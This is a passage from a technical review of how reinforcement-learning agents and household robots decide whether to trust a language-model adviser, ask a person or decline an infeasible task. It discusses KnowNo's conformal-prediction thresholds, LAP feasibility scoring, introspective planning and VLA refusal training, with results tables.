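Jain and Grossmann's agent can ignore its hints, and it learns when to do so through ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy comes to depend on hints in the kinds of scenes where following them tends to bring reward, and to disregard them elsewhere. The designer does not have to change the learning algorithm or set a threshold.

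They tested this in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions, and compared the language model's hints with perfect hints from a planning program. The table shows the final success rate in per cent when the agent received a hint every five steps.

| Task | No hints | Language model's hints | Perfect hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Go to a particular door | 74.2 | 75.0 | 96.4 |
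| Pick up an object described by its location | 17.2 | 29.5 | 42.1 |

On the easiest task, hints didn't change the final result, but they sped up learning. The agent with hints reached 50% success after 120,000 steps, while the agent without them took 1.08 million, nine times as many. On the door task, the agent with hints learned only 1.2 times faster. On the hardest task, the agent without hints never reached even 25% success.

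The door task gives the best idea of what bad hints cost. Perfect hints raised success by 22 percentage points and the language model's hints by less than one, even though 73% of the 30 hints that Jain and Grossmann checked were optimal. The wrong hints did no lasting harm, so the agent did learn not to depend on them. But it apparently could not tell right from wrong well enough to profit from the right ones. (The 30 hints came from all three tasks, so the hints about doors may have been worse than average.)

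The gain on the hardest task is also fragile. With a hint every ten steps instead of every five, success fell from 29.5% to 18.9%, barely above the result without hints. Success was 20.4% when the agent received the written instruction along with the hints, although one would expect the extra information to help.

### Trusting an adviser that is sure of itself

A language model's own confidence might tell the agent which hints to believe. Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, mix the adviser's preferences with the agent's:

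*P*_final = (1 − *H*) × *P*_LLM + *H* × *P*_agent

*P*_LLM and *P*_agent are the probabilities that the adviser and the agent give to each action. *H* is the adviser's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. It is low when the adviser puts nearly all its probability on one action and high when it spreads its probability over several.

Suppose the adviser gives "move forward" a probability of 0.9 and the agent gives it 0.3. If *H* is 0.2, the mixed probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and the agent will probably move forward. If *H* is 0.9, it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36, close to the agent's own 0.3.

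The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. In the larger of two rooms, it succeeded in 99.7% of 1,000 episodes with advice weighted by a measure of the adviser's confidence, in 72.3% with the same adviser but without that measure, and in none without advice.

We can learn little about bad advice from these figures, because the adviser gave hardly any. It was BERT, a small language model from 2018, and Bhatta and colleagues had trained it on optimal paths through the same kind of room until it picked the planner's action 99.17% of the time. They also used only one random seed, so we don't know how much the results vary from run to run.

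A deeper weakness of the formula is that the agent's experience can't change *H*, which measures the adviser's uncertainty. If the adviser is wrong but highly confident, *H* is close to 0, and the agent's own policy gets almost no weight, however often the same advice has failed before. Bhatta and colleagues note that language models often express high confidence in hallucinated answers. An adviser with high confidence in a washing machine that doesn't exist would keep sending the robot to it.

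### Learning from a flawed program

A language model can also give all its advice at once by writing a program that chooses the agent's actions. The program can run as often as necessary without calling the model again. In Kadkol and Wong (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote such programs as lists of rules. For example, if a locked door is directly ahead, the agent should open it, and if a key is visible, it should go to the key. Some of the programs made the agent walk in circles or alternate between the same few actions.

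An agent can start by copying the program's successful runs before its own training begins. During training, it still takes the program's action a quarter of the time at first, then less often. But it also copies the program's mistakes and has to unlearn them later.

Kadkol and Wong instead give the agent an estimate of how promising each situation is, without telling it what the program did there. First, a network learns to imitate the program. They run this imitator for 200 episodes and record the return that follows each observation *o*. A second network learns to predict that return, *V*(*o*). The agent then starts training with the value of every action *a* set to *Q*(*o*, *a*) = *V*(*o*). At first, it assigns a higher value to standing at the door with the key than to standing in a corner, but has no preference about what to do next.

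To test this, they took a program that solved a task with eight parts (find the key, pick it up, go to the door and so on) and replaced one or two parts with random actions. An agent without advice learned almost nothing. With one part randomized, most of the agents that started from *V*(*o*) reached a return of about 0.9 within roughly half a million steps. When the search for a box was random, the program itself earned only about 0.2, yet the agent eventually did nearly as well as the others. With the worst pair of random parts, the agent reached only about 0.6.

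Agents that copied the damaged program started well, but their returns fell to almost zero between half a million and a million steps, as their own learning overwrote the copied behaviour. By two million steps, most of those whose program had one damaged part had recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7. So when advice is flawed, it seems better to learn where the adviser's behaviour leads than to copy it.

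Random actions are a less harmful flaw, however, because an agent that moves randomly near a key will sometimes pick it up. With random actions in place of that part, the program still earned about 0.88. A hallucinating adviser makes the same mistake every time. If it wrongly places the key in another room, the agent will never pick up the key by accident, and its runs will contain few successes from which to learn *V*(*o*).

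### Two decisions: whether to ask and whether to follow

Most of these methods give the agent one setting for trust. Shihab and colleagues instead use one test to decide whether a call to the language model is worth its price and another to decide whether the agent should carry out the answer. The agent can get dangerous advice from a cheap call or pay more for good advice than it is worth.

The test for following advice uses a range of plausible values for each action. Let *L*(*s*, *a*) be the lower end of the range for action *a* in state *s*, and *U*(*s*, *a*) the upper end. The agent may carry out the advised action *a*_c only if

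*L*(*s*, *a*_c) ≥ max_*a* *U*(*s*, *a*) − ε

where ε is a tolerance that the designer sets. If the ranges contain the true values, the best available action is worth no more than the highest upper bound. The advised action is worth at least its lower bound, which lies within ε of that figure. Following the advice therefore costs at most ε compared with the best possible choice. An action that passes must also have an estimated value at least as high as that of the fallback policy's proposal.

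The test for asking comes before the agent knows the answer, so the agent has to predict it. For each possible answer *y*, it estimates a probability *p*(*y*) and works out what it would do on receiving that answer, which may be to reject it. The predicted benefit of a call is

Δ = Σ_*y* *p*(*y*) × value(decision after *y*) − value(decision without asking)

and the agent asks only if Δ − β ≥ *c*. Here *c* is the price of the call in units of reward, and β is a margin for error in the prediction. If the prediction is off by no more than β, the true benefit is at least Δ − β, so the agent never pays more for a call than it is worth. It will miss some useful calls. But whenever it decides not to ask, the true benefit is below *c* + 2β, so each missed call costs it less than 2β.

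The soap robot can show how this works, with invented numbers. It is exploring, and its fallback policy proposes to look in the hall.

| Action | Estimated value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Look in the hall | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Look in the utility room | 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| Load a washing machine in this room, which has none | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.10 |

With ε = 0.20, an advised action needs a lower bound of at least 0.68 − 0.20 = 0.48. Looking in the utility room meets that threshold, but loading the missing machine does not.

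Suppose the robot expects the adviser to suggest the utility room with probability 0.5, to suggest loading the missing machine with probability 0.3, and to return something unreadable with probability 0.2. The robot would look in the utility room if the adviser suggested it and in the hall otherwise. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.55, so the predicted benefit over looking in the hall without asking is 0.05. If β is 0.02, the robot asks when a call costs 0.01 but not when it costs 0.04.

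In this example, the hallucinated answer wastes only the call, because the robot already knows that the machine isn't there. In an unfamiliar home, its range for loading the machine might run from 0.00 to 0.90. The bar then rises to 0.70, so the utility room no longer passes either. The robot would reject good advice because it is unsure about a bad action. This is most likely to happen early in its learning, when it most needs advice.

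Whether advice helps also depends on what the agent would do without it. In their tests with real language models, Shihab and colleagues treat each answer as a proposed action rather than as evidence about the world, so the answer doesn't change the agent's estimates. An agent whose fallback policy always takes the action with the highest estimate would gain nothing from such a proposal. Advice can improve the agent's choice only when the fallback policy proposes a different action, as it does while exploring.

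### Results in BabyAI

Shihab and colleagues tested the method on two BabyAI tasks with the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model. In both tasks the agent has to go to a named object, and in the second the room also contains other objects. Each agent trained for 60 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment with 20 random seeds. The table gives the results with the smaller adviser, with calls totaled over the 60 episodes.

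| Method | Return, one object | Calls | Return, several objects | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always ask and follow the answer | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| Ask when uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| Ask when the predicted benefit justifies it | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Always asking was clearly worse than never asking, because the adviser's mediocre moves replaced those of a policy that was improving. Using the two tests avoided this damage with over 97% fewer calls. With one object, using them beat never asking by 0.029 ± 0.016 for the smaller adviser and 0.030 ± 0.015 for the larger one. With several objects, there was no gain with either adviser, and the agent still made about 60 calls without detecting that they were useless.

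All of these returns are low. An agent that reaches the object quickly earns close to 1, so even the best agent mostly failed during these 60 episodes. In a run of 500 episodes, the advantage shrank to 0.016 ± 0.022 by the end, which is consistent with advice mainly helping an agent get started. The longer run also used a different exploration schedule, so this evidence is not conclusive.

It is also unclear whether the agent gained anything by choosing when to call the adviser. To test this, Shihab and colleagues gave other agents the same number of calls but timed them differently. With one object and the smaller adviser, the agent beat randomly timed calls by 0.019 ± 0.018, but it did not beat them with the larger adviser or with several objects. It never clearly beat an agent that made all its calls at the beginning. The benefit seems to come from making a modest number of calls, which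 an agent can do on a fixed early schedule without any predictions.

The method chose well when to call the adviser in a toy problem where the researchers could compute the exact value of every call. It averaged only 0.12 calls per episode and captured 47% of the benefit an ideal adviser offered. So the logic of the test works, but the estimates it relies on are too poor with a real language model.

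The margin β has a similar problem. The version with the mathematical guarantee was about 2.14, which is more than any call could be worth, so an agent using it never asked for advice. The version that produced the gains was about 0.002 and has no guarantee. It covered the actual error on only 47% of the decisions where asking might have made a difference, against a target of 90%. A separate margin for those decisions raised coverage to 85%.

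Even this estimate depended on simulation. Shihab and colleagues copied the simulated world mid-episode and ran it forward both with and without the advice, which is impossible in a real kitchen.

### When the adviser is wrong half the time

Shihab and colleagues measured resistance to bad advice directly by replacing half of the adviser's valid answers with plausible wrong actions. An agent that used the test for whether to follow advice accepted about 65% of the correct answers and 48% of the corrupted ones. An agent without the test asked at the same moments and followed every answer.

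The test rejected bad advice at a rate only 17 percentage points higher than good advice. Switching it off raised the agents' return by 0.022 ± 0.022 with one object and 0.026 ± 0.015 with several. The test had rejected about a third of the correct advice, which lowered the return more than blocking bad advice raised it.

Other tolerances did not solve the problem. With ε at 0.05, no advised action ever passed, so the agent stopped asking. When half the answers were corrupted, it accepted 47% of the corrupted ones at 0.25 and 72% at 0.5. No setting reliably increased the return. Even when every answer was corrupted, rejecting more of them hardly changed the return, which suggests that many of the rejected actions were not very harmful.

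Language models also tend to repeat a mistake when asked the same question again. In a simple simulation of an adviser that repeats its mistakes, the test cut the share of wrong advice the agent followed from 88% to 23%. But it also rejected 65% of the correct advice, and the agent's return barely changed.

Return may be the wrong measure for such a test, though. An agent that takes a wrong step in a grid loses only a moment and can step back. If one piece of advice in a hundred could start a fire, a robot might sensibly be so cautious that it also rejected a third of its good advice. These experiments cannot show whether that much caution would be sensible, because none of the bad advice in them could do much damage.

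### What the agent needs in order to learn

Learning takes many attempts. Even in Jain and Grossmann's easiest task, the agent with hints needed 120,000 steps to succeed half the time. At one step per second, a real robot would take about 33 hours to complete that many steps, and 23 days to complete the two million in Kadkol and Wong's longest runs. Without some other source of knowledge, the agent also has to follow bad advice to discover that it is bad, which could be dangerous if the advice involves bleach.

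A robot can learn in simulation, where its mistakes do no damage. It can find out which shelves it can reach and which bowls are slippery, provided the simulator models them well. To learn how far to trust the adviser, the robot also needs a simulation in which the adviser makes the same mistakes it would make in a real home. A language model may make different mistakes when it reads a tidy text map of a grid than when it looks at a cluttered laundry room through a camera.

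An adviser's rare mistakes are especially hard to learn to predict. If the adviser is right 99 times in 100, experience will teach the agent to follow it, and the agent may never have seen a case like the hundredth. It needs to recognise the kind of situation in which the adviser goes wrong. Shihab and colleagues found some support for this in a small simulated problem where the adviser was 90% reliable in some states and 10% reliable in others. With 12 calls, the agent resolved 8.8 decisions when its predictor generalised between similar states, and 5.6 when its predictor learned about each state separately. A few features marked the unreliable states in that problem, but a real home may not have such clear markers.

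The agent's knowledge of its adviser can also go out of date, since a new version of the language model will make different mistakes. Shihab and colleagues tried to study a change in the environment by moving the goal halfway through training, but the result was inconclusive because their agents had already used nearly all their calls to the model.

Apart from the wildfire simulation, nearly all of this evidence comes from small grids, and most of the advisers are far weaker than current models. With a current frontier model as the adviser, always asking might well work better than never asking on the BabyAI tasks. Kadkol and Wong did use a recent model. It wrote an optimal program when it could refer to the full state of the grid, so they had to damage the program by hand. Better advisers reduce the need for learned trust in simple worlds, but they also give the agent fewer mistakes to learn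 from, so the remaining errors may be harder to anticipate.

Finally, a designer has to define the reward, and the usual choice of rewarding a finished task fails when the task is impossible. If the home has no washing machine, no action will earn the reward for putting soap in one. The robot can learn that following the adviser's suggestions doesn't complete the task, but its fallback policy can't complete it either. Unless the designer also rewards reporting the problem, the robot gets the same reward for stopping to report it as for searching the house all afternoon.

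## The case for asking a person when the model is unsure

A feasibility checker can show that a robot could put soap in a basin, but not that the person would want it there. Some researchers therefore want the robot to ask the person. On this view, the robot should act alone only when its uncertainty is low, and designers should set that threshold by measuring how often the language model is wrong rather than relying on its stated confidence.

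An agent needs an explicit rule for when to ask a person, because planners without one rarely ask, even when an instruction is ambiguous. The rule must also limit the number of questions, since a person who has to approve every step gains little from delegating the task.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, presented the best-known rule of this kind, KnowNo. One of their examples is an instruction to place a bowl in a microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. The instruction leaves the choice open, and the metal bowl could start a fire. KnowNo handles each step as follows:

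1. The language model reads the instruction and a list of the objects in the scene, then writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model receives these options as a multiple-choice question, and the system records the probability it gives to each letter.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. These options form the prediction set.
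4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person picks one or stops the task. If the right choice is E, the person supplies the missing action.

A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a longer description tends to score lower even when it is the better plan. The multiple-choice format avoids this problem because it compares the probabilities of single letters instead of whole sentences.

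Ren and colleagues set the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that relies on example tasks with known answers, called calibration tasks. Each task's score is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right option, so a high score means the model gave that option a low probability.

Suppose a designer has 19 calibration tasks and accepts an error rate of 10%. The designer sorts the 19 scores and takes the 18th smallest. If it is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Now someone tells the robot to "put the soap in the machine" (the probabilities are invented):

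| Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the soap in the washing machine | 0.55 | Yes |
| Put the soap in the dishwasher | 0.25 | Yes |
| Put the soap in the coffee machine | 0.15 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which machine the person means.

### Where the guarantee comes from

The choice of the 18th score follows from an argument about ranks. If the new task and the 19 calibration tasks all come independently from the same source, the new task's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the scores are ranked together. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, and so no higher than the threshold of 0.8. In that case, the model gave the right option a probability of at least 0.2, so the robot kept it.

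If the right option is the only one left, the robot carries it out. If other options remain, the person picks the right one. Either way the robot does the right thing, so it fails in at most 10% of tasks on average.

In general, with *N* calibration tasks and an accepted error rate ε, the designer takes the *k*th smallest score, *q*, where *k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. The robot keeps every option *y* with *p*(*y*) ≥ 1 − *q*, and

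P(the right option is kept) ≥ *k* / (*N* + 1) ≥ 1 − ε.

This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the model often gives the right option a low probability, the calibration scores are high and the threshold falls. More options then pass the threshold, and the robot asks more questions. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the robot asked a question in 86% of tasks, up from 67%.

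A stricter target needs more examples. An error rate of 1% takes at least 99 tasks. With only 19, the formula requires the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask a person.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration tasks, and a designer has only one set. With 19 tasks, the designer has about an 8% chance of drawing a set so unrepresentative that the true success rate is below 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks and tightened the threshold until they could be 99% sure of meeting the target with their particular set.

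Plans with several steps need one more change, because what the robot sees at each step depends on what it did before, so the steps are not independent. Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one example and score it by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan.

### Results with simulated and real robots

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions, such as putting one object "next to" another when the person had a particular side in mind. With a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than the alternatives did. One alternative, Simple Set, adds options from most to least probable until their combined probability passes a chosen level. KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set to achieve the same success rate.

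Ren and colleagues then tested real robots. One arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which the model knew only in part, and a wheeled robot handled objects in an office kitchen. The target was to succeed in 75% of trials with the arm and 85% with the wheeled robot.

| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 92 |
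| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| Sorting food | Never ask | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| Kitchen | Never ask | 62 | 51 | 0 |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate at sorting food, but the robot asked a question at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. The tests were full of deliberate ambiguity, so a robot in an ordinary home might ask less. In the kitchen tests, the plans met the guaranteed 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee doesn't cover such failures, since Ren and colleagues assume that the robot can execute whatever the planner chooses. They also assume that the list of objects is right.

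### LAP: adding feasibility to the score

KnowNo has the robot ask a person when the model spreads its probability over several options, so it gives little protection against a confident hallucination. Suppose the room has no washing machine, but the model gives "put the soap in the washing machine" a probability of 0.9. With a threshold of 0.2, only that option remains, and the robot acts without asking. If many calibration tasks contained such mistakes, the threshold would fall, but then the robot would ask more often on other tasks too.

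*LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language Model Planners* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) multiplies each option's probability by a feasibility score, much as SayCan does, but without training a value function. In the simplest version, the score is 1 if every object in the option appears on the list of detected objects, and 0 otherwise. The washing machine option then gets 0.9 × 0 = 0. The robot acts alone only when exactly one option is above the threshold, so if no other option passes, it asks a person.

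The object list would not rule out putting a metal bowl in a microwave, since both exist. For such cases, another version scores the action by the probability that a language model answers "True" when asked whether it is "possible and safe". This again has the weakness of using one language model to check another.

Mullen and Manocha multiplied the two scores and tested the result in a real kitchen, where a wheeled robot drove to objects and a person put them in its basket. At a success rate of 70%, the robot asked for help in 42% of tasks, compared with 63% using KnowNo's scores. In simulation, the object list alone cut the help rate from 30.1% to 8.9% at a success rate of 60%. These comparisons used a range of thresholds instead of one calibrated in advance, so KnowNo's guarantee doesn't apply to them. A designer could restore the guarantee by calibrating a threshold for the multiplied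 scores, since conformal prediction works with any score.

In most of these tests, the object list was correct. When a vision-language model wrote the list, it invented objects in four of 20 further trials. Mullen and Manocha found that a separate image detector helped screen out the invented objects.

### Needless questions and confident mistakes

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) measures two kinds of error, because a help rate alone doesn't show whether a robot asks at the right moments. The over-ask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot asks anyway. The overstep rate is the share of confident decisions that are wrong.

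Their own method gives the language model worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. People mark the valid options for a few hundred tasks, and the model explains why those options are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the system retrieves the three most similar tasks with their explanations, and the model reasons about the new case before choosing. The model can then name the valid options directly, or the system can apply conformal prediction to the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

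The table gives the results in per cent for GPT-4 on safety-focused household tasks. The target for both conformal methods was 85%.

| Method | Success | Asked for help | Over-ask | Overstep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

KnowNo met its target to within half a point, but it asked for help on half of the tasks that needed no question, and over a third of its confident decisions were wrong. It could still meet the target because the guarantee covers the average over all tasks. A robot can therefore succeed mostly on tasks where a person chose for it and still be unreliable when it acts alone, with nobody there to stop it.

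The direct version has no formal guarantee but did better on every measure except the number of questions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call conformal prediction the more conservative choice. A designer with a capable model may benefit more from better reasoning than from a formal guarantee, but only the guarantee lets the designer set the error rate in advance.

"Introspective Planning" also examines what the robot asks. If someone wants a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite or an apple, it counts as having asked for help, even though the apple is a wrong option. Some wrong options are also unsafe, and a tired person could pick one. In scenarios chosen because they were dangerous, 64% of KnowNo's prediction sets (the options the robot would offer) contained an unsafe option, compared with 6% for direct introspective planning.

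### Asking within a team

The number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot has 28 options, two robots have 784 combinations and ten have about 300 trillion. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) avoids this by having the robots choose in turn. Each robot's language model receives the earlier choices and has its own prediction set, so the person can tell which robot needs help. If a robot is unsure, the team first chooses again in a different order, and the robot asks a person only if that fails.

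In tests on 110 simulated household missions, teams of up to 15 robots asked the person directly when unsure. With a target of 90%, the plans were correct 94.59% of the time, and the robots asked for help with 4.44% of their decisions. At that rate, a mission with 45 decisions would still involve two questions on average. In a separate test with two robots, the same target and Llama 3 8B as the model, the help rate was 8%, compared with 30% for a single planner that chose for both robots.

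Changing the order in which the robots choose helped in two of the five cases where Wang and colleagues tried it. In one, the first robot hesitated between going to a water bottle and going to the fridge that contained it. When another robot chose first, its only remaining option was the fridge. Reordering avoids having to ask a person, but the new answer is not independent evidence, because it comes from the same model given a slightly different prompt.

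### When every option is bad

Choosing between options helps only if at least one is good. Wang and colleagues had one language model propose four joint actions for a whole team of robots at each step. The list contained a valid action in 95% of steps with one robot but only 20% with ten. Proposing more options for a team of three barely helped.

KnowNo's option E is meant for this case, but it doesn't separate an action that the model failed to think of from one that the robot can't perform. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address the second problem by starting from the robot's movements instead of written plans. The robot's policy proposes ten movements, and a learned simulator predicts the result of each. One VLM describes the results in words, and another judges which of them match the instruction. It can also answer "none of the above". After conformal prediction,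 the system does one of three things:

- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, the robot asks what the person meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the person to take over and correct its movements, and it learns from the corrections.

In one test, a real robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins. On 20 ambiguous instructions, an earlier system without calibration carried out a wrong action in 40% of trials. With calibrated questions, this fell to 10%, and success rose from 50% to 65%. In the remaining 25%, the robot rightly asked for help. After training on the corrections, it succeeded in 80% of trials but acted wrongly in 20%, because it no longer asked for help. The increase in wrong actions was only from two trials to four, so it may be chance.

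Yuan and colleagues assume that the simulated results and their descriptions are correct. They also treat a lack of skill as something a person can fix by guiding the robot's arm, which won't help if the home has no washing machine.

### Scenes unlike the calibration tasks

The guarantee fails if new tasks differ too much from the calibration tasks. A threshold set in tidy kitchens may be wrong for a cluttered laundry room, and a robot can't detect that difference from the threshold. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 tasks with unfamiliar objects and instructions. It succeeded on 80% with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4, against a target of 85%. The GPT-3.5 shortfall is small enough to be chance, but the new tasks were still fairly similar to the calibration tasks.

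A harder test gave much worse results. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks that differ only in whether the instruction is ambiguous. For instance, in a kitchen with a glass and a plastic food storage container, the robot is told to fill either "the glass food storage container" or just "the food storage container" with honey. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, KnowNo never asked for help. With two small Llama models, it asked about half the time, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. LAP rarely asked with any model.

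Ivanova and colleagues blame overconfidence, since the GPT models gave nearly all the probability to one option. That can't be the whole explanation, because they recalibrated the threshold on 100 of their own tasks, and overconfident mistakes there should have lowered the threshold until the robot asked more often. Perhaps the right action was often missing from the options, or the model's probabilities for the other letters were too close to zero to be useful. When they ran KnowNo on its original tasks, it worked roughly as Ren and colleagues had reported. The models are old, but the result is still a warning that a method with a proven guarantee can fail in practice.

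One remedy is to calibrate where the robot will work. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting examples in its owner's home, but labelling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single steps and four hours for longer plans. Wang and colleagues point to robust conformal prediction, which keeps the guarantee for tasks that differ from the calibration tasks by a limited amount. The designer has to guess how large that difference will be.

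### What questions cost the person

*A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) warns against flooding a human operator with questions. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants whose robot understood them every time but still explicitly confirmed each request reported more effort of their own. One "just wanted to press a skip button", but still wanted the robot to check when a misunderstanding was likely.

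A robot that doesn't ask questions also burdens the person, who has to watch for gaps in what it knows. *EgoAsk* (2026) compared three ways of teaching a household robot about a person's belongings. People felt less need to monitor the robot when it asked questions than when they had to decide what to tell it. Questions during the task scored highest for interruption, at 3.20, against 2.28 for questions saved until the end, but the later questions made people work harder to recall what had happened. Overall workload hardly differed. Saving questions until the end suits a robot that is learning preferences, but not one that is about to do something risky, such as pouring bleach.

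Researchers have tried to reduce the number of questions directly. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner to produce smaller prediction sets, which lowered the help rate in its experiments. *PACT* (2026) proposes a measure that charges for every question:

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that asks once per step and is always right scores 1 / 2 = 0.5. A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6, so it ranks higher. That ranking may be sensible when the robot is choosing a mug, but not when it is choosing what to put in a microwave.

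### When the person is wrong

KnowNo's guarantee assumes the person always answers correctly. If people make mistakes, the total failure rate is at most the accepted error rate plus the share of tasks in which the robot asks and gets a wrong answer. Suppose the accepted rate is 10% and the robot asks in 60% of tasks. If people are right 95% of the time, the bound on failures rises to 10% + 0.6 × 5% = 13%. If they are right 80% of the time, it rises to 22%.

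*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tests models with a simulated person who sometimes makes mistakes. After a robot fails, the model can ask this person for the cause. It can also answer that the cause "cannot be determined". The person's reply is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. The researchers chose these proportions, and a real person's reliability will depend on the question. For example, people usually know which mug they want but may not know whether the robot can lift it.

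The person may also not know that the washing machine is missing. If the robot only asks them to choose between "washing machine" and "basin", they may pick the washing machine, which the robot still cannot find. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* recommends a question that includes what the robot has found, in the form "I cannot find X, but I can see Y". The person can then direct the robot to another room, accept the basin or drop the request.

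## The case for models that decline

A feasibility checker needs a plan to inspect, and KnowNo needs a person to answer its questions. A VLA working while its owner is out has neither. Some researchers therefore want the model that plans or controls the robot's movements to decline an impossible task itself and explain why. It already receives the camera image and the instruction, so it could detect, for example, that the room has no washing machine.

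VLAs don't learn to decline from ordinary training, in which they imitate demonstrations of tasks that were possible. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), robots received empty, neutral or nonsensical text instead of a task. They should have kept still, but π0.5 and two versions of GR00T N1.7, both widely used VLAs, never did. In over 60% of these episodes, one version of GR00T completed a task it hadn't been given.

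### How a model learns to say no

Researchers usually teach a model to decline by taking recorded demonstrations, changing each instruction so that it no longer fits the scene, and replacing the recorded movements with a refusal. They then train the model on a mixture of altered and ordinary demonstrations.

*RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces over 14,000 "defective" instructions for CALVIN, a simulated desk with a robot arm. For most, a program replaced part of an existing instruction with something the scene lacked, so "go push the blue block" became "go push the orange block". Other replacements changed the object, its shape or size, or the movement. GPT-4o wrote the unsafe and nonsensical requests. About half of the training instructions combine several changes.

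One model that declines defective instructions joins a language model to a separate policy that moves the robot's arm. In training, the answer to a valid instruction begins "Sure, I will" and ends with a marker that tells the policy to act. The answer to a defective instruction begins "Sorry, I can not" and ends with a marker for rejection. The two parts are separate partly because training a vision-language-action (VLA) model on movement damages its reasoning.

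Each test run began with a defective instruction, followed by ordinary tasks in unfamiliar wording. On the last of these tasks, RationalVLA's success rate was 14.5% higher than the other systems'. But the score excludes the defective instruction, so the gain doesn't show how often the model declined. The gain may have come partly from a better understanding of the unfamiliar wording.

A designer can also prompt a model to decline. Prompts have raised planners' abstention rate to about 90%, but they disrupted valid tasks in *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026), a test of vision-language-action models.

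### A model that questions the instruction

In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA to suggest a correction as well as to refuse. Their method, Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA), builds on a VLA called LLARVA, which takes a prompt containing the type of robot, the task and the robot's recent joint positions, and outputs the next movements and a predicted path for the gripper across the image.

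They wrote two kinds of false-premise instruction for nine simulated tasks:

- Some name a plausible object from a related task. If the scene has a jar and the instruction is to close "the blue safe", the model should answer "I don't see a safe in the current scene. Do you mean jar?"
- Others are absurd, such as an instruction to open "the top elephant" when the scene has a drawer. The model should say that it can't find an elephant and end the exchange.

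The training data contained 800 episodes per task. About 20% of episodes included an absurd instruction, and about 65% included a plausible one at a tenth of their steps. Hsieh and colleagues taught the model both to move and to refuse by training it to predict the next piece of the correct output, whether that was a movement or a sentence.

IVA was tested on 25 episodes of each task, with one valid instruction and one false one for every episode. It detected all of the plausible false premises and an average of 95.6% of the absurd ones (100% on seven tasks and 80% on the other two). LLARVA detected none, but the comparison reveals little because LLARVA wasn't trained to decline.

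A more serious limitation of the test is that Hsieh and colleagues changed the instructions but not the scenes, so the scene for closing a jar always contained a jar. A model could score well by learning that the word "jar" belongs with that scene and "safe" does not, without checking whether the jar is there. A harder test would keep the instruction and remove the jar, which is closer to the case of the missing washing machine.

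IVA's suggestions are a clear improvement on silent substitution because they give the person a chance to object. A question such as "Do you mean the shower?" would have let the person stop the planner that turned on a shower in place of a washing machine.

### When the scene outweighs the instruction

A VLA can't decline an instruction that has little influence on its movements. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained on images alone succeeded in 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that also received the instructions. When the scene nearly determines the task, a model can learn to act on the scene and ignore the instruction.

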